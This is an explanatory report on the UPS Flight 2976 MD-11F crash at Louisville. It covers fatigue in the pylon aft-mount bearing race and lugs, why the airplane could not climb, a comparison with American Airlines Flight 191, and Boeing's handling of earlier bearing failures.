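After the docket opened, people used software, including AI tools, to approximate the cockpit audio from the published image. On May 21, the NTSB announced that its docket system was "temporarily unavailable," according to Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026). This cut off public access to the files on all its investigations. When the NTSB restored general access, it at first kept 42 dockets closed, including the one for Flight 2976, according to Particle.news' *NTSB Restores Public Docket as It Reviews AI Recreated Cockpit Audio*. By May 30, the Flight 2976 docket was public again, and 41 others were still under review.

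## Why did the engine and its pylon come off the wing?

The left engine and pylon came off because both lugs of the pylon's aft mount broke. The damage seems to have begun in the bearing that the lugs held. The bearing's steel race cracked all the way around and split in two. Fatigue cracks grew in the lugs, and the remaining metal broke as the nose came up for takeoff.

NTSB staff presented this sequence at the May 2026 hearing. AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports* describes their animation as starting with fatigue cracking in the race, followed by cracking and fracture of the lugs. Aviation Week stated after the hearing that cracking in the race caused the accident, but the board's members have not adopted that or any other cause. The laboratory has established where the parts broke and which breaks include fatigue. The order of the breaks and the link between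 the race and the lugs are inferences, some stronger than others.

### How the joint carries load

When the rear of the pylon pulls down on the aft mount, each lug hangs from the bearing's ball like a ring on a peg. A bolt runs through the ball, and the wing clevis holds the bolt. The pull presses the top of the lug against the ball and stretches the metal on either side of the lug's hole. As long as the ball holds, the lug can come off only by breaking.

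In the wreckage, the NTSB found the bolt and bearing still attached to the clevis, and each lug broken on both sides of its hole.

The race is normally a single ring that passes through the holes in both lugs, so it can transfer load to both, and its ends sit flush with the lugs' outer faces.

### The groove inside the race

The bearing on N259UP appears to have been part number S00399-1, whose race has a groove around its inner surface. The NTSB calls this a "design recess groove," and Aviation Week describes it as a 0.25-inch lubrication channel, which would spread grease between the ball and the race.

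A groove weakens a ring by thinning its wall and concentrating stress at the groove's edges, because force that would have passed through the missing metal has to go around it. Fatigue cracks tend to start where the stress is highest. Shin, the investigator-in-charge, told the hearing that the groove created a structural weak point and that cracks formed at its edges, NTD reported.

The laboratory's findings on the broken race closely match that description. According to the NTSB's January update, fatigue cracking began at the edge of the groove around the entire circumference of the race. It grew outward through the wall and covered about 75 percent of the fracture surface. The rest was consistent with overstress.

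A scratch or a flaw in the steel would usually start a crack in one spot, so cracking that starts all the way around a ring suggests a weakness that also runs all the way around, as the edge of the groove does. The four earlier failures that Boeing described in its 2011 service letter had also started at the groove. Boeing's replacement bearing, part number S00399-523, has no groove.

The extent of the fatigue cracking also suggests that an ordinary load could have caused the final break. With three-quarters of the wall cracked through, the remaining quarter had to carry the whole load. Under the same load, the average stress in that quarter would have been about four times that in a sound wall.

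Poor lubrication could have added stress to the steel race by keeping the ball from turning freely, so that it dragged on the race each time the pylon moved. The grease-like remnants in the bearing do not show whether it had enough working grease before the crash.

It is also uncertain when the race broke. AVweb's guest post on the hearing lists five fractured races reported between 2002 and 2009, on airplanes that had flown between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. N259UP had flown 21,043 cycles. Its race may have lasted longer than those five, or it may have broken much earlier and stayed in the airplane. The bearing may also have been a replacement. The NTSB's preliminary report and January update give neither an installation date for the bearing nor an estimate of when the race split.

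### How a broken race could damage the lugs

A race that breaks around its circumference becomes two shorter rings, one forward and one aft. The rings can then slide in opposite directions until they stick out of the holes in the lugs. Boeing's 2011 letter described this movement, and mechanics had identified the earlier failures when they saw the displaced pieces.

The ball's shape is a likely reason for the movement. The inside of the race is curved to fit the ball, so the ball presses partly sideways on any part of the race away from the midline. At an angle θ from the midline, the sideways share of the contact force is sin θ, or about a third at 20 degrees. In an intact race, the forward and aft pushes cancel because the steel holds the two halves together. Once the race has split, each heavy load can push the halves a little farther apart. If the halves still grip the holes in the lugs,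 they will tend to drag the lugs apart too.

This account is simplified and the angle is only an illustration, but mechanics found the kind of damage it predicts on other airplanes. In a case reported to Boeing in 2002, the race had broken in half and the forward lug had bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches, about the thickness of a bank card, between the tops of the two lugs, according to Aviation Week. In another case, reported in 2008 or early 2009, the gap was 0.027 inches.

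On the airplane with the 0.027-inch gap, the race had broken and the lugs had bent, but an eddy current inspection found no cracks in the lugs. This supports the NTSB staff's sequence, in which the race breaks before the lugs crack, over the possibility that the lugs crack first and the race breaks because they no longer support it. On another airplane, in September 2007, a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug, and the crack was too large to grind out.

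The evidence from these airplanes makes it much more likely that the race also broke first on N259UP. It does not prove what happened there, and it does not come from a single mount followed over time as it got worse.

Shin's presentation, as NTD reported it, covered uneven loading as well as bending. The halves of a split race may no longer press evenly on both lugs, and a half that has slid partway out of its hole touches less of the metal. Parts of the lugs then carry more load than their designers intended on every flight. An FAA witness told the hearing that a failed bearing does not directly break the lugs but could make them less resistant to fatigue. David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering, also blamed the "collateral damage" to the lugs. UPS has an interest in how the NTSB describes the failure, since Boeing's letters had not mentioned lug damage, but Springer's account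 of the damage agrees with those of the FAA and the NTSB's staff.

A mount can hold with a broken race for at least some time. Lee reported that the race had migrated out of its hole on the three other UPS MD-11Fs with failed bearings, but their engines were still attached. Flying Magazine's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (2026) reports cracks in the lugs of those three airplanes, but Lee, Aviation Week and the NTSB staff's account in AVweb all describe the damage as broken or migrated races.

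### The four breaks in the lugs

Under a microscope, the surface of a fatigue crack often has striations, fine parallel ridges that mark successive positions of the crack's tip. It may also have crack arrest marks, larger lines where the crack stopped for a while, whereas an overstress break has neither striations nor arrest marks.

Investigators can also use the two kinds of surface to work out which damage came first. In a report on a different accident, in which a main landing gear broke, the NTSB described a small thumbnail-shaped crack with arrest marks and fatigue striations. The overstress features spread outward from that crack, so it must have been there before the final break.

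The table lists the laboratory's findings for the race and the four breaks in the lugs. Clock positions are as seen from behind, and "inboard" means toward the fuselage.

| Part | Position of the break | What the laboratory found |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Around the whole circumference | Fatigue from the edge of the groove, covering about 75 percent of the surface, and overstress |
| Aft lug | Inboard, near 2 o'clock | A fatigue crack where the hole meets the lug's forward face |
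| Aft lug | Outboard, near 9 o'clock | A fatigue crack where the hole meets the lug's forward face |
| Forward lug | Inboard, near 2 o'clock | Fatigue cracks along the surface of the hole |
| Forward lug | Outboard, near 9 o'clock | Overstress only |

Both cracks in the aft lug started on the edge nearest the forward lug. If the broken race was pushing the top of the aft lug backward, one would expect cracks to start there because the push would stretch the lug's forward face. Bending the top of an upright ruler backward stretches its front face in the same way. The NTSB has not published this explanation, but it also fits the gaps on the earlier airplanes.

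The outboard side of the forward lug was probably the last of the four places to break. It had no fatigue, so it was presumably sound until a single load tore it. Cracks had already weakened the other three places, which would have left more of the load for the fourth. The aft lug had cracks on both sides and probably broke before the forward one, but this depends on how deep the cracks were, since one deep crack can weaken a lug more than two shallow ones. The preliminary report and the January update give no crack sizes for the lugs.

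Flying Magazine reported that the two lugs failed simultaneously. That can be true of the final break, which may have taken a small fraction of a second, but the fatigue must have taken longer. Counting the striations can give a rough number of flights over which the cracks grew if each striation corresponds to one heavy load per flight, but investigators first have to establish which loads made them. The tops of the lugs escaped the fire at the crash site, so their surfaces may be easier to read than the race's. In November 2025, aviation safety expert Anthony Brickhouse said that the NTSB would study when the metal began to crack and when the stress became too much for it, according to AviationPros' *Boeing MD-11 plane that crashed had fatigue cracks, NTSB says*. The two NTSB documents give no age for the cracks.

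The NTSB reported no preexisting fractures or deformation on the forward top flange of the aft mount, a different part of the fitting from the lugs. The same article applies this finding too broadly, to the structure as a whole, but the fatigue cracks in the lugs were older than the final break. The finding helps rule out damage to the flange as the source of the failure, which is relevant because NTSB (1979) traced the loss of a DC-10's engine at Chicago to damage from improper maintenance.

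### Why the second lug did not save the airplane

Boeing had relied on the fail-safe pair of lugs when it assessed the earlier bearing failures. But one lug could protect against the failure of the other only if it was still strong when the other broke. Both lugs on N259UP held the same bearing, so when the race split, it could damage both. The laboratory found fatigue in both lugs.

The aft lug's share of the load would therefore have passed to the forward lug, which was already cracked on its inboard side. The increase would also have been sudden, which is harder on metal than a gradual one. An undamaged forward lug might have held, but this accident provides no evidence either way.

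Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, told the hearing that the FAA had mistakenly expected the failure of one lug to be "very visible and very obvious," NTD reported. If it were, a mechanic could find the broken lug before the second one failed. On N259UP, cracks were growing in both lugs at an edge or inside a hole, where the clevis and the bearing would have hidden much of the metal.

At the hearing, NTSB member John DeLeeuw, a former airline pilot, questioned what "fail-safe" meant and asked for more data to quantify it, according to Flying Magazine. For two lugs around one bearing, useful data would include how much load the second lug can carry, both when it is new and when it has a crack of a given size.

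The right wing's mount is a useful comparison because it was on the same airplane and had probably carried similar loads. The right engine stayed on its pylon. The crash tore the pylon away from its mounts, which investigators found about 87 feet from the engine, but the right aft mount was still attached to its clevis. That joint had survived an impact that broke the pylon's structure next to it. Neither the preliminary report nor the January update describes the condition of the right mount's race or lugs. A cracked race there would point more strongly to the design, while a sound one would suggest that something besides age had affected the left mount, such as a difference in lubrication or in when the bearings were installed.

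### Why the mount broke at rotation

Aviation Week reported that tension on the cracked lug was highest right after rotation. The engine's position helps explain this. The engine hangs below and ahead of the wing, so its weight tends to pull the front of the pylon down and push the rear up against the wing. Takeoff thrust has the opposite effect. Because it acts below the wing, it tends to swing the engine forward and up around the forward mount and pull the rear of the pylon down, away from the wing.

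Raising the nose adds to that pull, because the air then meets the engine's casing from slightly below and lifts the front of the engine. At rotation, the aft mount has to resist this lift while the engines are still near full power.

An ordinary takeoff load could have been enough to break the mount on November 4. The flight data recorder held data from 24 flights, including the last, so the same joint had withstood at least 23 takeoffs in the preceding days or weeks. Fatigue cracks could have grown a little during each one, until the remaining metal could no longer carry the load of a normal rotation. The trip to Honolulu may have added to that load, because an airplane heavy with fuel generally needs more thrust and a higher takeoff speed than the same airplane on a short flight. The recorder did not measure the load in the lugs, so its data cannot directly show how much this mattered.

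The engine probably did not fail first and shake the pylon loose. All three engines were performing normally until about 17:13:11, when the left engine's data became unreliable, and an engine failure at takeoff would not explain fatigue cracks that were already in the mount. Investigators found pieces of fan blade on and beside the runway, and a fan that breaks up in flight can vibrate violently, but the blades more likely broke as the engine came off or when it hit the ground.

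Sources differ on when the fire began. Flying Magazine's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* describes flames around the left engine during the takeoff roll. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the fire ignited on the engine as it passed above the fuselage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), describing the NTSB's photographs, puts the first flames slightly earlier, when the rear of the engine was starting to detach. Both the NTSB and the Inquirer have the fire beginning as part of the separation.

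The timing of the recorder's fire signal also fits a fire that started when the engine separated, although the engine's other data were already unreliable by then.

The lack of a fire warning in the cockpit is weaker evidence. A Boeing representative told the hearing that the warning system does not activate during roughly the first 400 feet of flight, to avoid distracting busy pilots. The airplane never came close to that height, so a fire warning is also an unlikely source of the unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording.

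### How the engine went over the fuselage

When the lugs broke, the rear of the pylon could drop while the forward mount still held. The engine and pylon therefore pivoted forward and up, as Aviation Week describes, before breaking away from the wing. The photographs show the rear of the engine coming loose first, which supports this account.

The engine's thrust probably drove much of the motion. With the rear of the pylon detached, nothing balanced the thrust from below the wing, so it could swing the engine upward around the forward mount. Air striking the raised engine from the front and below would have pushed it further in the same direction. The forward mount then came away with the pylon, and investigators found both mounts with the pylon on or near the runway.

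Boeing officials told the hearing that they had concentrated on keeping the pylon's structure intact and preventing fuel spills if the airplane landed with its wheels up or away from an airport. According to Flying Magazine, the officials said there was no structural requirement that the pylon stay attached, because the designers had not considered that it might separate completely from the wing.

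Once free, the engine and pylon slowed while the airplane continued forward beneath them, and they passed over the rear fuselage. Neither Aviation Week nor the NTSB's preliminary report explains why they also moved sideways, from the left wing toward the middle of the airplane.

Investigators recovered the engine from the grass about 8,700 feet from the start of the 11,877-foot runway. The engine was moving forward at about 300 feet per second when it came off the wing, so it must have separated some distance before that point.

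## Why could the airplane not climb after losing the engine?

The NTSB has not yet explained why Flight 2976 climbed no higher than about 30 feet (FlightGlobal, *UPS inquiry yet to explain MD-11F’s failure to climb after shedding engine*). A three-engine jet must be able to lose an engine late in the takeoff roll and still climb on the other two, so the loss of the left engine's thrust alone should not have brought the airplane down.

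According to the published data, the airplane kept its speed but stopped climbing, so its remaining thrust was only about enough to balance its drag. Either the other two engines produced less thrust than they should have, or the damaged airplane had more drag than two fully working engines could overcome, or both.

### When an engine comes off instead of just stopping

In an ordinary engine failure, the engine stops producing thrust but stays on the wing. The airplane keeps two-thirds of its thrust, and the dead engine adds drag. If the left engine fails, the unopposed thrust of the right engine turns the nose to the left, and the pilots correct with the rudder and ailerons, which adds some more drag. The wing keeps its shape, and the pipes and wires between the wing and the engine stay connected.

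When an engine tears away with its pylon, the airplane loses their weight and drag, which by itself helps it climb. The best figures for this come from American Airlines Flight 191, the DC-10 that lost its left engine and pylon at Chicago in 1979. According to the NTSB's *Loss of engine and stall on takeoff* (1979), the engine and pylon together weighed 13,477 pounds, about 3.6 percent of the airplane's takeoff weight of 379,000 pounds. Losing them moved the center of gravity slightly backward, well within the permitted range, and 11.9 inches to the right, which the pilots could correct for.

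The damage an engine leaves behind when it tears off is more serious than the loss of the engine itself. On Flight 191, about 3 feet of the wing's leading edge came off with the engine. A torn leading edge disturbs the air flowing over the wing, which reduces lift and adds drag. Broken pipes can drain hydraulic fluid and feed fuel to a fire, and cut wires can disable instruments and warnings far from the wing.

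On Flight 2976, a fire broke out where the pylon had been attached to the wing and burned until the airplane hit the ground. Neither the NTSB's preliminary report nor its January update describes damage to the wing's leading edge or gives the takeoff weight. The landing gear was also still down, as shown by the left main gear striking the warehouse roof. Pilots normally raise the gear soon after the airplane starts to climb because it causes a lot of drag.

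### How much thrust the airplane had to spare

An airplane can use surplus thrust to climb, to speed up, or to do some of both. As a fraction of its weight, the surplus is:

(thrust − drag) ÷ weight = climb rate ÷ speed + acceleration ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 17:13:11 the airplane's groundspeed held at about 184 knots, or 311 feet per second, so the acceleration term was close to zero. The thumping that may have been the landing gear hitting the roof came about 13 seconds later. Even if the airplane had gained all of its 30 feet in that time, it would have climbed at an average of 2.3 feet per second, which corresponds to surplus thrust of about 0.7 percent of its weight.

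The real surplus was probably smaller, because a witness saw the airplane stop climbing and start to lose height. Close to the ground, air flows around a wing in a way that reduces drag, but this benefit fades as the airplane rises. An airplane that can barely maintain a height of 30 feet may therefore be unable to maintain 200 feet.

Flight 191 climbed much better at first. It lifted off at 159 knots, and 20 seconds later it was back at 159 knots and 325 feet higher. By the same formula, ignoring changes in the wind, its surplus thrust averaged nearly 6 percent of its weight. A jet closely related to the MD-11 could therefore climb after losing its left engine, the engine's pylon and part of the wing's leading edge. Something else must have kept Flight 2976 from climbing, such as a heavier load, more drag or a weaker tail engine.

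### The two remaining engines

The pilots advanced the throttles of both remaining engines soon after the separation. According to the NTSB's January update, the FDR also recorded the speeds of the two main rotating assemblies in each engine. In the right engine, both speeds rose and then held steady until about three seconds before the data ended. By then the microphones were picking up the first crashing sounds, so the impact probably caused the change at the end.

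The tail engine's speeds showed "minor perturbations," according to the update. The update does not mention a rise like the one in the right engine, although the pilots had advanced both throttles. The omission may only be a matter of wording, but if the tail engine did not respond, the airplane was short of thrust when it needed to climb.

People had suspected the tail engine within hours. Witnesses on the ground saw streaks of flame coming from it, and AeroInside suggested that the departing left engine might have made it fail too. Daily Kos' *Tragedy in Louisville* (2025), a blog post from the following week, also speculated that debris from the left engine or wing could have gone into the tail engine, leaving too little thrust to climb.

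The idea is physically plausible. The left engine passed over the rear fuselage, close to the tail engine's intake at the base of the fin. A jet engine that takes in debris can surge, meaning the airflow through its compressor breaks down and may briefly reverse. A surge often causes loud bangs and shoots flames out of the engine. Smoke, burning fuel or very turbulent air from the left wing could also cause a surge.

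The recorder data are evidence against a complete engine failure, because a wrecked engine would normally slow down sharply and the recorder showed only small disturbances. The data are weaker evidence against a surge, because the heavy rotors can keep most of their speed while thrust briefly drops.

A partial loss of thrust from the tail engine could have been enough to keep the airplane from climbing. At takeoff, one engine on a large three-engine jet produces thrust equal to roughly a tenth of the airplane's weight. Half of that is about 5 percent of the weight, nearly all the surplus thrust that Flight 191 had. The published description of the tail engine's data does not show a loss that large, but it gives rotor speeds, not thrust.

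The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026) reported the debris theory alongside the NTSB's finding that neither of the other engines was on fire. That finding does not rule out a surge, because fire detectors sense heat around the outside of an engine, and a surging engine can shoot flames from its exhaust without setting them off.

The fan blade fragments on runway 17R are also ambiguous. If they came from the left engine, as seems most likely, they show that it shed hard debris, but not that any of it reached the tail. If a fragment came from the tail engine, it would be strong evidence that something had damaged its fan. All three engines were of the same make, so the type of blade alone may not identify the source. Surviving serial numbers or a count of the blades missing from each engine could. Neither the NTSB's preliminary report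 nor its January update identifies the engine that the two fragments in the laboratory came from.

On Flight 191, the tail engine ran normally after the left engine went over the wing. Its fan speed rose gradually from 101 to 107 percent during the climb. A separated engine can therefore fly over this kind of airplane without disabling the tail engine, although its path may differ each time.

### Slats, hydraulics and warnings near the pylon

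On the second day of the May hearing, the NTSB asked Boeing and the FAA what equipment a pylon can damage when it breaks away from the wing. Fuel, hydraulic, electrical, fire detection and slat components are near the pylon, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*. Slats are panels along the front of the wing that slide forward for takeoff and landing so the airplane can fly more slowly without stalling.

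The MD-11 has eight slat segments on each wing, two between the fuselage and the engine pylon and six outboard of the pylon, according to *Supporting technical information A98H0003*, from an earlier accident investigation by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. If the slats on one wing retract at low speed, that wing can stall while the other keeps flying, and the airplane rolls, as happened at Chicago.

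Boeing told the hearing that the slats on Flight 2976 stayed extended after the engine came off, WAVE/WKYT reported. Boeing has an interest in showing that its systems worked, and the news report does not give the evidence for its statement. Investigators may be able to check it, since a flight data recorder can store slat positions, as the one on Flight 191 did. If Boeing is right, the slat retraction that brought down Flight 191 did not recur at Louisville, and the search for an explanation shifts toward thrust and other sources of drag.

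Boeing said that McDonnell Douglas had changed the hydraulic systems after the Chicago crash, and its witnesses described protections that keep the slats in place if hydraulic pressure is lost. The abbreviation list in the NTSB's *2026 UPS Hearing Agenda* (2026) includes a "slat balanced relief valve," which is probably one of these protections.

The MD-11 also has an automatic backup for hydraulic power. When the airplane is flying below 17,750 feet with its slats, flaps or landing gear out, a controller monitors the core speed of each engine. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, if any falls below 45 percent, the controller turns on pumps that use the pressure in one hydraulic system to drive another. It also turns on a pump if pressure in a system drops below 2,400 pounds per square inch. This works well when an engine merely stops, because the fluid is still in the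 pipes, but a pump cannot keep up pressure for long in a system that is losing fluid through a torn pipe.

Neither the preliminary report nor the January update gives hydraulic pressures for Flight 2976. The airplane's path suggests that the crew had some control, because it stayed close to level for most of the flight and came to rest about 550 feet to the left of the runway's extended centerline. A complete loss of hydraulic power would also have taken time to develop, and the flight lasted only 22 seconds by Aviation Week's count.

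FAA rules offer little protection against this kind of accident. Both the rules and Boeing's design work treat a lost pylon mainly as a fuel-spill risk in an emergency landing, and designers do not have to show that an airplane could keep flying after losing one at takeoff. They must, however, plan for a rotor that bursts and throws fragments out of the engine, and Boeing's witnesses said that the wiring for the MD-11's fire shutoff valves runs outside the likely path of such fragments. Board members also raised a 1989 DC-10 crash, presumably United Airlines Flight 232, in which the tail engine burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems.

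Steve Chisholm of Boeing testified that the airplane suppresses the fire alarm's sound near the ground and in the first 25 seconds of flight, but that the left engine's fire handle and fuel switch would still have lit up. The lights may have drawn the pilots' attention to that engine, but they could not have shown that it was gone.

A Boeing engineer also said that the engine would have damaged wiring as it tore away, triggering the fire alarm. Broken wires could therefore have caused the FDR's change from "no fire" to "fire", so the change may not show when the fire began.

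### American Airlines Flight 191

On May 25, 1979, a DC-10 with 258 passengers and 13 crew took off from Chicago's O'Hare airport for Los Angeles. Its left engine and pylon broke off during rotation, went over the top of the wing and fell to the runway. The crash killed everyone on board and two people on the ground, 273 in all.

Mechanics had damaged the pylon weeks earlier. American Airlines had removed the engine to inspect the spherical bearing at the rear of the pylon, and workers improperly used a forklift to reinstall the engine, former FAA and NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti told the Associated Press. A forklift holds a heavy load only roughly in position, so a small movement can press the top of the pylon hard against the fitting under the wing. The damage was in the flange at the top of the pylon's aft bulkhead, which the NTSB's reports on Flight 2976 call the aft mount. The cracked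 bulkhead later broke under takeoff loads.

The pilots used right rudder and aileron to level the wings and held the nose 14 degrees up, the angle the cockpit display gave for a climb on two engines. At first the airplane accelerated, reaching 172 knots and about 140 feet in nine seconds. After that it kept climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute but lost roughly a knot every second.

The airplane was by then exchanging speed for height. Slowing from 172 to 159 knots releases enough energy to lift an airplane about 190 feet, if drag and thrust are in balance:

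(290² − 268²) ÷ (2 × 32.2) ≈ 190 feet

Flight 191 gained about 185 feet over the same period. It had almost no surplus thrust left, so its early climb is a better measure of what the two remaining engines could do than its later climb.

The airplane began to roll left at 159 knots and 325 feet. The departing engine had damaged the hydraulic system, causing the left wing's outboard slats to retract and raising that wing's stall speed. The right wing's slats were still extended, and it kept producing lift. The airplane was still 6 knots above V2, the speed that should have been safe with an engine out, but V2 no longer applied to a wing with retracted slats.

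The pilots had little chance of working this out. The separation had cut power to some of the airplane's electrical equipment, including the cockpit recorder, the stall warning and the system that should have told them that the slats on the two wings did not match. Lowering the nose to gain speed might have saved the airplane, but the prescribed procedure did not allow for a wing that stalled early. The airplane kept rolling despite full opposite control until its wings were past vertical, and it crashed after 31 seconds of flight.

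The NTSB found that the probable cause was the one-sided stall and the roll, which it attributed to the slat retraction, the lost warnings and the maintenance damage. Contributing causes included the design of the pylon attachment and slat system, poor FAA oversight, the failure of airlines, the manufacturer and the FAA to share information about earlier maintenance damage, and the "intolerance of prescribed operational procedures to this unique emergency." The crash led to the grounding of 274 DC-10s worldwide.

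Guzzetti called the two accidents "eerily similar," though the structures failed in slightly different places, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Plane That Crashed Had ‘Fatigue Cracks’ in Engine Mount* (2025). The accidents were most alike in the first second or two.

| | Flight 191 | Flight 2976 |
|---|---|---|
| When the engine came off | During rotation | Shortly after rotation began |
| Source of the pylon's failure | Maintenance damage to the aft bulkhead | Fatigue cracks in the race and lugs |
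| Slats | Outboard slats on the left wing retracted | Stayed extended, according to Boeing |
| Tail engine | Sped up gradually | Small disturbances |
| Right engine | Close to its takeoff setting | Sped up, then steady until about three seconds before the data ended |
| Greatest height | About 350 feet | About 30 feet |
| How the flight ended | Rolled past 90 degrees and hit an open field | Struck a warehouse roof, then other buildings |
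| Deaths | 273 | 15 |

Investigators found no earlier fractures in the Louisville mount's forward top flange, the area that mechanics had damaged on Flight 191's airplane. After losing its engine, Flight 191 had enough thrust to climb but lost control because one wing stalled. Flight 2976 barely climbed, and the published evidence does not point to the same kind of roll. Changes that McDonnell Douglas made after the Flight 191 crash may have prevented a repeat of the slat failure, but they could not make up for lost thrust or extra drag.

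### The NTSB's performance study

In January 2026, the NTSB said it would use the FDR and other engineering data in an airplane performance study. The study is meant to determine why the airplane's altitude "did not substantially increase" after the separation and how losing the engine and pylon affected its handling.

In such a study, engineers calculate the forces on the airplane from its recorded speed, attitude and acceleration, and compare them with the manufacturer's figures for an undamaged airplane. If they can calculate the thrust of the tail and right engines, they can estimate how much drag the airplane had. Low thrust from the tail engine would support the surge theory, while normal thrust from both engines would point to damage on the left wing. The handling results should show how much control the pilots had and whether a different nose angle would have gained more height.

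The NTSB also planned a test in an MD-11 simulator in Louisville on November 8, 2025. A simulator is useful for studying an ordinary engine failure, but engineers would have to change its aerodynamic model to represent a wing with the engine and pylon torn off. Any result would depend on how accurately they knew the damage.

The NTSB does not appear to have released the performance study as of early December 2026. Its web page on the accident, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff*, still lists January 14 as its update date and links to the preliminary report and the January update, but not to a performance study or a final report.

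## What was known about earlier bearing failures, and why did no mandatory order follow?

Between July 2002 and December 2022, mechanics found ten broken bearing races in the aft mounts of other MD-11s. Boeing learned of seven of them and the FAA of four. In at least four cases the lugs were also bent or cracked. Before the crash, the FAA never ordered airlines to inspect or replace the bearings, mainly because Boeing had concluded in 2007 that a broken race did not endanger the airplane. Boeing repeated that conclusion to airlines in 2011.

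### The ten earlier failures

The dates and flight cycles in the table come from AVweb's guest post on the hearing, and the descriptions of damage come from Aviation Week. The three most recent cases were on FedEx freighters, according to Air Data News (2026).

| When | Operator | Flight cycles | What mechanics found | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Unidentified | 8,515 | Race broken in half; forward lug bent, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the lugs | Boeing |
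| August 2007 | FedEx | 8,663 | Broken race | FAA |
| September 2007 | Unidentified | 6,058 | Broken race and cracked lug | Boeing and FAA |
| October 2008 to February 2009 (three failures) | UPS and at least one other | 11,172 and 13,650 | Broken races; in one case, bent lugs with a 0.027-inch gap | Boeing; the FAA probably learned only of the UPS case |
| 2017 | Unidentified | Not reported | Deformed lug | Boeing |
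| June 2020 to December 2022 (three failures) | FedEx | Not reported | Broken races | Nobody outside FedEx, for the December 2022 case |

NTSB staff told the hearing that they had found nine operator reports covering ten broken races, according to AVweb. The dated cases fit that count if one report covered two races, which gives five reports from 2002 to early 2009, one from 2017 and three from 2020 onward. AVweb gives only two dates between May 2008 and February 2009, but Aviation Week counts three failures in those months, two of them probably on the same airplane.

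Boeing's February 2011 service letter, which told operators about four failures on three airplanes, supports this reconstruction. The September 2007 failure and the three that followed it would match that count if one airplane had two broken races. In that case Boeing left out the July 2002 failure, which had produced the larger of the two measured gaps between lugs.

The figures for who knew what also add up. Two failures appear in both Boeing's total and the FAA's, and FedEx reported the December 2022 failure to neither:

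7 + 4 − 2 + 1 = 10

Boeing therefore knew of five failures that the FAA did not, and the FAA knew of two that Boeing did not. The two that both knew about were probably the September 2007 failure and the later one at UPS, because Boeing handled them through its continued operational safety (COS) process, which includes telling the FAA.

Some published counts are less reliable. NTD reported that mechanics found the ten failures within 15 years, but the period was about 20 years. Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026) counts seven failures before Boeing asked to postpone a major inspection of the lugs and three after the FAA agreed. The dated cases divide into six before and four after, because Boeing learned of the deformed lug in 2017, after the FAA had agreed.

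Lug damage is the most important pattern in the list. Boeing knew about all four cases, three of them by February 2009. The September 2007 case also shows that serious damage could occur on an airplane that wasn't very old. That MD-11 had a broken race and a cracked lug after 6,058 flights, less than a third of the number N259UP had made when it crashed.

### Boeing's safety decision in 2007

Boeing judged the lug crack from September 2007 too large to grind out, so it recommended replacing the whole aft mount.

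Boeing also had to decide whether other MD-11s were at risk. It classified the failure as a COS event, and its internal safety review board took up the case. The board decided that the failure posed no safety problem, since a broken bearing "will not cause the lug joint failure," according to documents that Aviation Week quotes. Boeing gave three reasons:

- Its analysis of a crack in a lug showed "practically no growth."
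- If one lug failed, the other would hold the pylon.
- Mechanics would find the damage during visual inspections. A general and a detailed visual inspection were each due every 60 months, on alternating schedules, so someone would look at the mount every 30 months.

#### Crack growth

A claim of almost no growth depends heavily on the load that engineers assume. For many metals, they estimate how far a fatigue crack advances in each load cycle with the Paris law:

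*da/dN* = *C* (Δ*K*)^*m*, where Δ*K* = *Y* Δ*σ* √(π*a*)

Here *a* is the length of the crack, *N* is the number of load cycles, and Δ*σ* is the range of stress in each cycle. *Y* depends on the shape of the part, while *C* and *m* depend on the metal. *m* is often around 3, in which case a 25 percent increase in the stress range makes a crack grow about twice as fast, since 1.25³ is about 1.95.

A broken race can bend the surrounding lug and load it unevenly, so the loads with an intact race are a poor guide to those with a broken one. An analysis that used the original loads could greatly underestimate crack growth in a damaged mount, even if it correctly predicted very slow growth in an undamaged one. Aviation Week does not give the loads Boeing used, so it is not clear whether this was the mistake.

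The cracked lug was a reason to doubt the analysis. Within at most 6,058 flights, its crack had become too large to grind out. If cracks in lugs hardly grew, Boeing needed another explanation for the crack's size, such as a manufacturing flaw or a single heavy load. Either was possible, but Boeing would have had to establish one before assuming the same thing could not happen on other airplanes.

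#### The second lug

A backup makes a structure much safer when the main part and the backup fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each lug has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming dangerously weak during some period. If the two chances are independent, the chance of both lugs becoming weak is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that a broken race is what weakens the first lug, and that half the time it weakens the other one too. The chance of two weak lugs is then:

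1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

These figures are invented, but they show how much the safety of a paired design can depend on the two parts failing independently. In this example, the shared bearing makes the loss of both lugs 500 times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both parts from a single cause a common-cause failure, and on the MD-11 that cause could be the bearing race that both lugs held.

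In 2002, Boeing learned that a broken race had bent a lug and opened a gap in the mount. This was a reason to test how much load the two lugs could carry after a race had broken, instead of relying on the strength of an undamaged second lug. It did not prove that both lugs would fail, because a bent lug may still be able to carry the load.

#### Visual inspections

The visual inspections were supposed to deal with any remaining danger, and mechanics had found the earlier failures by seeing the displaced halves of the bearing race. No engine had separated from any of the earlier airplanes.

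But mechanics could see this only after the halves had moved. A race that had cracked deeply, or split without moving, could still sit level with the outside of the lugs. Nobody can tell from the known cases how many failures the inspections missed, because mechanics could report only the broken races they noticed.

The 30-month interval also gave limited protection because the aircraft made many flights between inspections. N259UP averaged about 620 flights a year, or about 1,550 in 30 months. Only the detailed inspection required a close look at the mount, and it came once every 60 months, or about 3,100 flights. The inspections could work only if a weakened lug lasted that long and its damage was visible.

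When Boeing made its decision, the instructions for these inspections did not tell mechanics to look for a race that had moved. Boeing added that check afterward.

The backup lug also depended on the inspections more than Boeing's list of reasons suggests. If one lug breaks and nobody notices, the airplane keeps flying on the other, possibly for years, with no backup. A fail-safe design of this kind needs an inspection that reliably finds the first failure before the second part fails.

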